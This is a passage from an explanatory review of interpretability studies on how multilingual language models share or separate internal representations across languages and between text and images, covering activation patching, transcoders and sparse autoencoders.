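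The prompts are a more serious limitation. "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" looks like an entry in a grammar table, and models have probably seen many such tables in training. The circuit that completes these prompts might not be the one that makes verbs agree in ordinary sentences. The subject is also a pronoun right before the verb, so the model doesn't have to carry information past another noun, as it does in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's sentences. Gidi and colleagues chose this format because it kept the tokens aligned and made the models more likely to give the right form.

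They also dropped a language from a model's results if fewer than 50 prompts passed their filters for tokenization and correct answers. Five of the original 34 languages dropped out of the study entirely, so the results probably favour languages the models know well.

Because the correlations ignore the sign of each score, they would not reveal a head that helps in one language and hinders in another. The study also covers only attention heads, not the neurons that turn a number signal into a verb. Above all, Gidi and colleagues never move a signal from one language to another, so they can't tell whether the shared heads carry the same signals.

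### Moving agreement signals between more languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two small Llama models. They studied 15 languages, though not every language had prompts for each kind of grammar. For number agreement, they used sentence openings such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".

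They trained a direction $a$, of length 1, to control the verb. Let $b$ be the internal state on one prompt and $s$ the state at the same place on the other half of the minimal pair. The intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b+(s\cdot a-b\cdot a)\,a$$

so the new state matches $s$ along the direction $a$ and $b$ in every other respect. If $a$ is (1, 0), $b$ is (−2, 5) and $s$ is (3, 1), the new state is (3, 5). To test a direction learned in English on Italian, Boguraev and colleagues took both states from Italian prompts. Only the direction came from English, so the change could work only if that direction also carried number in Italian.

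Training selects a direction that changes the answer, so it might find one that alters predictions for reasons unrelated to agreement. To check this, Boguraev and colleagues also tested the directions on unrelated answers such as "dog" and "run", and on two other grammatical constructions. In all four models, the directions affected agreement in other languages more than these controls. The finding extends Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result beyond Gemma and beyond English and Spanish, although most of the languages are European.

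Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax. This is hard to attribute to grammar alone, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share vocabulary and tokens. But shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

Rahbar also moved directions between languages and measured how strongly XGLM preferred the correct sentence to the incorrect one. The directions came from the classifiers, so they represented correct versus incorrect agreement rather than singular versus plural. On average, another language's direction increased the preference by 2.85 nats more than a random direction of the same size, which multiplies the odds of the correct sentence by about 17. The increase was larger than with random directions in 223 of 272 ordered pairs of languages. A language's own direction increased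 the preference by 6.21 nats more than a random one.

However, Rahbar found no reliable link between this advantage and syntactic distance. Treating the 272 pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 of them, so one unusual language can affect many results. When Rahbar instead treated the 17 languages as independent, the p-value was 0.155. Boguraev and colleagues' statistical model allows for some languages transferring better than others overall, and their directions didn't depend on classifiers that sometimes failed. Even so, the evidence that agreement signals work across languages is stronger than the evidence that they work less well as grammars diverge.

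## Patching concepts and facts from one language into another

The English number direction that flips Spanish verbs between singular and plural encodes one small piece of grammar. Researchers have also moved meanings between languages to test whether a model forms the same internal representation of a book when it reads "Buch" in German and "libro" in Spanish, and whether it recalls facts by the same steps in every language. They usually copy the whole residual stream at one token instead of adjusting a single direction.

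### Moving a book into a prompt about a lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, translate single words. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a word to translate. They write concepts in capitals, so BOOK is what "book", "Buch" and "libro" have in common. A source prompt about BOOK and a target prompt about LEMON might end like this:

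- Source: Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
- Target: Français: "citron" - 中文: "

Without a patch, the model should continue the source prompt with "libro" and the target prompt with 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon"). Dumas and colleagues patched the source prompt's state at the last token, the opening quotation mark, into the same place in the target run, one layer at a time, and recorded the probabilities of four answers. The table shows which answer was most likely, on average over 200 pairs of prompts:

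| Answer | What the copied state supplied | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither the language nor the concept | 0–11 |
| "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language only | 12–16 |
| "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Both | about 16–31 |
| 书 ("book" in Chinese) | The concept only | none |

If the patch happens at layer 14, the source state already encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but not what the answer is. The target run still attends to "citron" as it would without the patch, and produces "limone". So at the last token, the model determines the output language before the concept.

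Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent concepts separately from languages, so that it first identifies the concept LEMON and then converts it into Chinese. Or its representation of a concept might always be tied to a language, and it would translate directly from the French representation of LEMON to the Chinese one. With ten languages, the first explanation would require ten converters, one for each output language, while the second would require 90, one for each ordered pair of languages.

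To get the missing answer, 书, the patch has to move the concept without the language. A patch at the last token can't do this, because the Italian instruction is already there when the concept arrives. Dumas and colleagues instead copied the state at the last token of "Buch" into the last token of "citron", at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model answered 书 when the patch started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Starting later didn't work, because the final quotation mark had already received LEMON. But a model that translates directly could also pass this test, by translating the German "book" into Chinese.

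### Averaging a concept over five languages

To distinguish the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the state for BOOK over five source prompts, each with a different input and output language, and patched in the average. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

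so the concept part survives intact. For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept and the states for BOOK are (4, 3) in German, (4, −1) in Spanish and (4, −2) in Russian. Their average is (4, 0), which still means BOOK. If each language had its own code for the concept, the states might be (4, 3), (−3, 1) and (−1, −4). These average to (0, 0), which the model may be unable to use.

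Averaging over several languages made 书 more likely than patching from a single German prompt did. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts didn't help, so the benefit came from using several languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when the model represents a word poorly in one of them. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept closer to the same time.

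Dumas and colleagues also patched the averaged state into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition instead of a translation. Llama 2 7B defined the source concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself, or better. The researchers scored the definitions by using a separate language model to measure their similarity to reference definitions.

These experiments are good evidence that states from different languages are compatible. It is less clear that the states are neutral between languages, because they would also be compatible if the model converted every word into something close to its English representation. In the main averaging test, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so one of the source prompts contained the word the model had to produce. The concepts were also simple, mostly things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words like the German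 "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no ready equivalent in other languages.

### Shared concepts during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied this method to 26 checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations. They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the averages, which removes the problem with the Chinese source word. For a French-to-English target, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They counted an answer as right only if the model produced the whole word, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

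For most language pairs, EuroLLM produced the patched-in concept at least as accurately as it translated the same concept without a patch, even early in training. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of the model's 4 trillion training tokens. Unpatched accuracy was easier to match at the very start, when unpatched translation was poor and much of the output was gibberish.

Körner and colleagues also took states from prompts that only ask the model to copy an English word. If EuroLLM first learned concepts in English and only later shared them with other languages, these states should have worked much better than the averaged states early in training. They had a small early advantage when the answer was in English, but the averaged states did at least as well when it was in Chinese or Russian. This is also some evidence that the shared states are not just English ones, though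 the comparison favours the averaged states because the English states came from a single language pair.

The patch improved accuracy most when the output language was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, which matches their shares of the training data. The input language mattered much less, as expected, since the patch replaces most of the model's representation of the input word. Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian translation improved in the last tenth of training. Körner and colleagues suggest this is because the developers added texts translated between many languages at that point, not just to and from English. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% then, so either change could be responsible.

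Some of the apparent gains from patching come from resolving ambiguous source words rather than from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The expected answer was "attorney", but EuroLLM could translate the word as "avocado" without the patch, and it produced "attorney" with it. Most of the source languages have separate words for the two meanings, so the averaged state indicates which one is intended, while the French prompt leaves it ambiguous. Similarly, the patch changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", though both are correct.

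Words with the same spelling in two languages caused another apparent gain. EuroLLM tended to copy the French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the patch it gave the expected "tower". The model may already have been able to translate the word without the patch. These cases weaken the claim that averaging produces a better representation of a concept. They weaken the case for shared concepts less, because that case depends on the averaged state remaining usable, not on its beating ordinary translation.

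Native speakers also classified the wrong answers and judged more of them partly right (such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor") than completely wrong, so the averaged states carried some of the meaning even when they did not produce the right word. For the rarest words, patching made French-to-English and Spanish-to-English translation worse.

Two larger models gave similar results. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, patching already worked at the first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. That checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, too late to show how the shared concepts developed. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English dataset that contained small amounts of other languages, probably by accident. The averaged states worked there too, but not as well as the English ones, and they improved during training.

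### Which steps of factual recall languages share

A model could share concepts early and still recall a fact in one language but not in another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that factual recall across languages develops gradually during training, and that models recall a fact more accurately when it is common in the training data. Models seem to recall some rare facts in one language because they learned them in another.

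Models that answer "The capital of France is" have to combine a subject (France) with a relation (capital of) to get an object (Paris). Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied these steps in three multilingual models: XGLM, a 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, and mT5. They copied the last token's state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. Suppose that the English prompt is "The capital of France is" and the other prompt is "La capital de Italia es" ("The capital of Italy is"). The answer depends on what the copied state already contains:

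- "Roma" means that it contains neither the answer nor an instruction to use English.
- "Rome" means that it contains the instruction to use English but not the answer.
- "Paris" means that it contains the answer, in English.
- "París" would mean that it contains the answer but not the language.

All three models often gave answers of the "Rome" type but rarely the "París" type, so the language reaches the last token before the answer does. To find out when the relation arrives, Fierro and colleagues kept the subject and changed the relation. For example, they copied a state from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). When they patched the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered with the capital in the second prompt's language, here "París". The copied state therefore contained the relation but not yet the language.

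In these two models, the relation arrives first, then the language, then the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time. mT5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one network processes the prompt and a second generates the answer. Every layer of the second network has access to the first network's final output.

Dumas and colleagues say this order is the opposite of the one they found in translation. The two results seem compatible, because in both the model determines the output language before the answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the model builds a description of what to do at the last token, then applies it to the subject. In translation, the output language is part of that description from the start.

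Fierro and colleagues conclude that languages largely share their representations of subjects and relations, but that models extract the answer in a way specific to each language. The "Rome" answers support the claim about subjects, because the model applied an instruction from an English prompt to a subject it had read in another language. However, all the copied states came from English, and the researchers used only facts that the model recalled correctly. EuroLLM recalled 2,332 facts in English but only 42 in Japanese, too few to include, so the conclusion applies to languages that a model handles fairly well.

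Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, looked at what happens when recall fails. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and converted the last token's state after each layer into a prediction, as Merullo and colleagues had done for the past tense. When the model answered a non-English prompt correctly, the English answer typically became the top prediction around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language replaced it in the last few layers.

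The model got only 21.3% of the facts right. In 21.7% of the errors, it reached the correct English answer but didn't convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never became the top prediction. Lu and colleagues found that information about the relation reached the last token less often in other languages than in English. At layer 16, the relation was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of the others.

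They then added two vectors to the residual stream, one to encourage recall and one to encourage translation. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by nearly 38 in the weakest language. Many of the errors therefore came from failing to use knowledge the model had. But putting five examples in the prompt raised accuracy even more, so the vectors are more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a fix.

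### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require the model to find one fact and use it to look up another. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

They traced circuits for such questions with attribution patching and found many of the same neurons in different languages. One neuron responded to the United States and another to Washington, whatever the language of the text. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. On the questions used for this test, removing the 40 most important heads reduced accuracy from 87% to almost zero, while removing random heads had little effect.

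On their account, the knowledge is present in all these languages, but the shared heads route information to the wrong place in some of them. In the Anna Faris example, the English prompt activates neurons for America and the Italian prompt activates neurons for Canada. When Sun and colleagues strengthened the America neurons and suppressed the Canada neurons in the Italian run, the answer changed to "Washington".

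This shows that those neurons affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the heads caused the error, because the intervention acts on the neurons directly. The model might have associated Anna Faris with Canada earlier. The wrong country also can't fully explain the error, because the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

If the heads are at fault, training only those heads should help. Sun and colleagues did this with 2,000 Japanese examples that the model had got wrong in Japanese but right in a language with more training data. They tested the result on 1,000 other questions in each of eight languages:

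| Part of the model trained | Japanese | English | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| Everything | 22.4% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| 40 most important heads | 20.3% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| 160 most important heads | 19.6% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 100 least important heads | 17.1% | 26.7% | 17.6% |

Training the 40 most important heads doubled accuracy in Japanese and raised it in the other seven languages. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, a relative gain of about 22% (the paper's introduction gives 15%). Scores on a set of general tests fell by less than one point on average, compared with about 25 points when the researchers trained the whole model.

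But training the 100 least important heads raised the average by 2.2 points, two thirds as much. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the heads that supposedly misroute information. The model may have learned something more general from the examples, such as how to approach this kind of question. The English results also suggest this, because accuracy rose by more than four points after training on Japanese, although the routing was supposed to work in English already. The general scores could have held up because training changed few parameters, regardless of which heads they were in.

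It is also unclear how often models answer such questions step by step. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested questions that require information from two documents. In up to 33% of multilingual cases, models answered the full question correctly but failed to work out the intermediate fact when asked for it separately. In about 18% of cases, they answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong. A circuit that goes from the person to the country to the capital may therefore describe only some of a model's answers.

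### One state, different circuits

A successful patch shows that the rest of the target run can use a state from another language, but not that the same components produced the state in both languages or would have used it.

Suppose that in a German-to-Italian prompt, MLP layer A recognises "Buch" and writes BOOK into the residual stream, head B moves BOOK to the last token, and MLP layer C turns it into "libro". In a French-to-Chinese prompt, layer D recognises "citron", head E moves LEMON, and layer F turns it into 柠檬. The two circuits have no components in common. If A and D write concepts in the same format, a patch from the German prompt still works, because E moves BOOK and F turns it into 书. The patch bypasses D and doesn't test whether B could replace E or C could replace F.

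Even the account that Dumas and colleagues favour requires a separate circuit for each output language to turn the concept into a word. Fierro and colleagues found a difference of this kind in factual recall. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention layers mostly extracted the answer in English, while MLP layers often did so in most other languages. A state from an English prompt can therefore be usable in a Spanish prompt even if the two languages rely on different components to extract the answer.

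Lu and colleagues provide a more direct example, though it compares two tasks rather than two languages. Llama-3.2-3B converts an English answer into another language both when it recalls a fact and when a prompt asks it to translate a word. In both cases, the English answer is present in the last token's state at layers 21 to 25, and MLP layers 22 to 27 do most of the conversion. But the neurons in those layers respond differently, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two tasks.

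Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's states in translation and factual recall, then added it at layer 21 during factual recall. The neurons then behaved more as they do in translation, and the share of correct English answers that the model converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The states for the two tasks contained the same answer, but other information in them determined how the later layers processed it. Patching a whole state can also copy this other information, so a successful patch can't be attributed to the concept alone.

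A failed patch is not conclusive either. In EuroLLM-1.7B, patches at the source word stop working reliably after about layer 14. As in Llama 2, attention may already have copied the word's information to the last token by then, in which case patching the source word would not change the answer even if the representation were fully shared.

Evidence about the components requires comparing or swapping them. Sun and colleagues provide such evidence by finding seven heads in all four languages, although some may be general-purpose. A stronger test would measure the Italian circuit's faithfulness on the English questions.

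## Shared and language-specific features within one circuit

Each of the seven heads that Sun and colleagues found in all four languages could do several jobs, and only some of those jobs might be the same in every language. A head shared by two languages can also receive language-specific signals, as happens on the indirect-object task. Some researchers divide a component's activity into features to separate what it does for every language from what it does for only one.

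### From neurons to features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue that whole attention heads and MLP layers are too coarse because they play many unrelated roles across different texts. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for unrelated tasks contain mostly the same MLP layers. Single neurons are smaller, but they often respond to several unrelated concepts too. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

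Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The model could use the pattern (1, 0) for "small", (−0.5, 0.9) for "opposite" and (−0.5, −0.9) for "French". The first neuron reacts to all three, so removing it would affect all three. But if only one concept is present at a time, the pattern across both neurons identifies it.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also used to find the tense features, search for such patterns. They approximate an internal state $h$ as

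$$h \approx b+\sum_f z_f d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the value of feature $f$ (zero for most features), $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $b$ is a constant.

A transcoder has a similar structure, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons, which lets researchers calculate how strongly one feature affects another. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

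Replacing all the MLP layers in this way gives an approximate copy of the model. For an 18-layer test model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the original attention patterns fixed, so that the copy's output matches the original's exactly. They then draw an attribution graph of the features' effects on each other and on the answer, and prune it to the most important parts. Because the copy could match the output through a different mechanism, they test the graph by changing features in the original model.

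### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, "petit" in French and 小 in Chinese, with each prompt ending in an opening quotation mark. The attribution graphs had much the same structure in all three languages:

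1. At the word for "small", a group of features represents small size.
2. At the last token, features in the middle layers represent that the prompt asks for an antonym.
3. Together, these activate features that promote words for "large" in many languages.
4. Other features at the last token register the language of the prompt, partly from the quotation mark, and help select the word in that language.

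The task therefore has an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and an output language. Lindsey and colleagues changed each of these separately by suppressing one group of features in Claude and activating another:

| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
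| Operand | Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | The prompt's language | Another language | The same answer in the other language |

The first two swaps are good evidence that the languages share signals, because features found in English had the expected effect in French and Chinese. The swaps are also more specific than patches that copy a whole state to move a concept between languages, since that state may contain a lot of other information.

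However, the synonym features had to be much more active than in the prompt they came from. The intervention set them to six times their original level, though it began to work at about four times, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. The features may capture only part of how Claude represents the operation, so amplifying them may make up for the rest.

The graphs also leave out an important step. The antonym features help turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the method holds attention patterns fixed and so can't trace this effect. The swaps avoid this problem because the researchers ran them on Claude itself.

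It is also unclear how much of the circuit is the same in each language. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in three languages and influence the answer in only one. Some of the missing features may have narrowly missed the pruning threshold, but the gap between the two counts is another reason not to infer a shared circuit from shared activity. The example is also a selected success, as Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

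### Feature sharing and model size

To see whether sharing extends beyond such simple prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on a range of topics into French and Chinese. They recorded which features were active anywhere in each version and computed the intersection over union for each pair of languages at each layer. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the languages shared more features in the middle layers.

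According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

Anthropic concludes that shared circuitry increases with model scale, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general trend. Each model also needs its own transcoder. One transcoder might learn a single feature for "large", while another learns separate features for "grand" and 大. The second would show less overlap even if both models treated the languages the same way.

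### Changing the mixture of training languages

The mix of languages in the training data could matter as much as model size. Brinkmann and colleagues, who found the shared grammatical features in Llama and Aya, suggested that training mostly on one language might encourage such sharing. A model trained on a balanced mixture might instead learn separate abstractions for each language and never merge them.

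Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The English share of the data ranged from 90% to 20% across these models, and the other languages divided the rest equally. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English.

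They then gave every transcoder feature a multilingual score, which measures how evenly its activity is spread across languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language $l$, and $L$ is the number of languages, the normalised score is

$$\frac{-\sum_l p_l\log p_l}{\log L}$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all languages scores 1. With five languages, a feature that has 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each of the others scores 0.48.

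In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't require English or any other dominant language, and they formed even with balanced data.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a fundamental architectural property, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Four-layer models trained on simple stories didn't show the pattern, and the 12-layer models are tiny by current standards, though Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly. The score can also be high for reasons that have little to do with meaning. For example, a feature that responds to numerals in every language would score 1.

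The attribution graphs provide stronger evidence of both shared and language-specific features. On prompts such as a list of the seasons ending in "are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features for the same meaning in several languages. Circuits for determiners, such as "the", were mostly language-specific.

In the last layers, the graphs showed a few features that are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues set the features for the prompt's language to zero and added those for another language, using values from a translated prompt. This substantially raised the rank of the right word in the new language, but making it the top prediction usually required changing other features or searching for the right strength.

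In Claude, the researchers instead changed the language through features in the first few layers. The two results are compatible because the late features in Harrasse and colleagues' models get language information from earlier features and from the tokens.

The early and late layers may also explain some of the differences in performance between languages. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model's first layers, up to layer 3, put them back together. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed most in the late layers. A model could therefore do worse in Arabic than in English even if both languages share the middle of the circuit.

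Earlier work on neurons put more emphasis on separation between languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) called language-specific neurons "the key to multilingual capabilities" in the subtitle of their paper. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) cites that paper for the finding that such neurons can steer the output language.

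This is consistent with a circuit that finds the answer with shared features and uses separate ones to choose the language, but not with one set of components doing everything in every language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026), which studies why models sometimes switch language mid-response, also describes two interacting processes, one in which small groups of neurons track the intended language and one that represents meaning.

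### Do models pass through English?

Even if languages share the middle layers, those layers could still work in English, with the model translating into English at the start and out of it at the end. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* using Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, the technique Merullo and colleagues used to turn middle-layer states into predictions.

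One prompt asked for the French word "fleur" in Chinese, after four example translations. The model correctly answered 花, but in the middle layers the logit lens gave "flower". On average, prompts that called for a Chinese translation went through three stages in the 80-layer version of Llama 2:

| Layers | Prediction from the logit lens |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Close to uniform over the whole vocabulary |
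| 41–70 | Mostly the English word |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word |

English also came first when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, but Chinese rose alongside English when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, while most of the Russian, German and French words, taken together, were not. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own token for the word.

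The logit lens detects only the part of a state that points towards the vectors for output tokens. In the middle layers, this part was small, and it grew sharply only around layer 70, where the prediction switched to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues therefore don't conclude from these results that Llama 2 thinks in English.

Suppose a state is (2, 6, 20), where the first coordinate represents language, the second represents the concept of a flower, and the third holds information that doesn't directly affect the next token. The token vectors for "flower" and 花 are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Their dot products with the state give logits of 8 and 4, so the logit lens gives "flower" about 55 times the probability of 花. But the state's English component is small, and most of the state represents other things.

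Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. One possible mechanism appears in Claude, where the features that promote "large" in many languages often have a stronger direct effect on the English word. The logit lens might rank the English word highest when applied to these features, even though they aren't specific to English.

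English also appears to be Claude's default output. Features that detect English quotation marks work mainly by suppressing other features that would push the answer away from English, rather than by promoting the English word directly.

The model trained without English can't have translated into it, so shared middle layers don't require translation into English. Llama 2 may still translate, because a model trained mostly on English could come to rely on it. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the data increased. The other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. More English data seems to bring the shared representation closer to English, but this is a weaker effect than making English the language the model computes in.

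### Shared features that aren't interchangeable

Bogdanov and Huang tested whether a feature's value in one language works in another when the feature is active in both. They used school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models each wrote out a solution to every problem in every language. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

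They trained sparse autoencoders that represent each state with at most 128 active features. To compare two solutions to the same problem, they aligned the tokens by counting backwards from the end of the reasoning. For each feature active in both states, they replaced its value in one language with its value in the other. For example, if an English state has features A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, and the German state has A = 5, B = 1.5 and D = 4, the patched English state has A = 5, B = 1.5 and C = 2.

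Finally, they measured how much the patch changed the model's prediction at the end of the reasoning, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They divided the change by the number of swapped features. A lower result means the shared features are more interchangeable.

In Gemma-3-4B, 87 to 96% of the features active in one language were also active in another, compared with 4 to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B. But the average disruption per swapped feature was similar, at about 0.014 in Gemma and 0.012 in Llama. At Gemma's layer 15, where 96.5% of features were shared, swapping their values changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. A model can therefore use nearly all the same features for two languages, but with values that are not interchangeable.

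Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder that learns to give similar features to states from the same problem, whatever the language. They measured the similarity between languages with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when problems that have similar states in one language also have similar states in the other. The new autoencoder raised the CKA at nearly every layer, but it often failed to make the features more interchangeable:

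| Model | Features shared with the ordinary autoencoder | Rise in CKA | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

Llama had the largest rise in similarity but improved at fewer than half of its layers. Similar representations are therefore poor evidence that one language's features can replace another's. The two Qwen models had much the same pattern despite their different sizes, while models of similar size differed a lot, so size can't be the only factor in how much languages share.

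The experiment is less informative about how much of the disruption comes from language. Bogdanov and Huang used one solution per problem in each language, so their same-language control replaced a solution's values with identical ones and changed nothing. Swapping values between two different English solutions might also cause disruption, because positions the same distance from the end could fall at different points in the reasoning. Testing such swaps across several English solutions would show how much disruption to expect without a change of language.

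The results may also depend on the scale of the states given to the autoencoders. The researchers trained the autoencoders on normalised states but ran the main swaps on states at their original scale. When they repeated the swaps with normalised states at six layers, the autoencoder that had performed better now performed worse at three of them, all in Llama or Phi. The Qwen results held. The Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps, so its very high sharing might depend on the original scale.

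Gemma's shared features may also be mostly general-purpose, like the heads that appear in circuits for unrelated tasks. With the ordinary autoencoder at layer 21, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same problem in another language. But in most other tests, values from a different problem were more disruptive, which suggests that the shared features there carry information about the problem.

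Bogdanov and Huang inspected the most consistently shared features in four of the models. Many responded to the punctuation at the end of the reasoning, and one responded to the word that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish. Others marked the start of a step. These features track the structure of a written solution, so their presence across languages is little evidence that the models do the arithmetic the same way in each language.

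## Text and image versions of a task use different components

A language model receives both English and Chinese as tokens from one vocabulary, but pictures go through a pretrained image encoder first. Text and images therefore differ more as inputs than two languages do. Nikankin and colleagues compared the circuits for text and image versions of the same task to explain why vision-language models tend to answer a question less accurately when the information is in a picture than when it is in words.

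### Five tasks in two forms

Each task has a text version and an image version that end in nearly the same question:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | A generated picture of such objects | How many trees are there? |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as 10*48 | A calculation in large black type on a white background | What is the result? |
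| Colour ordering | A sentence that lists a green, a yellow, another yellow and a cyan object in a row | A picture of four coloured objects | What colour is the third object from the left? |
| Factual recall | The name Dennis Rodman | A photograph of an athlete | What sport does this athlete play? |
| Sentiment | A description of a child running through a field of daisies | A picture generated from such a description | Is the scene happy, sad or neutral? |

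In other factual recall prompts, the model has to name the country a landmark is in or the instrument a musician plays. The colour task always uses four objects because three were too easy for the models and five were too hard.

The list, name or picture comes before the question. Tokens receive no information from later text, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the picture. In the counting task, the model has no information while it does so about whether it will have to count trees or cups.

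The table shows how often each model answered correctly:

| Model (text / image) | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
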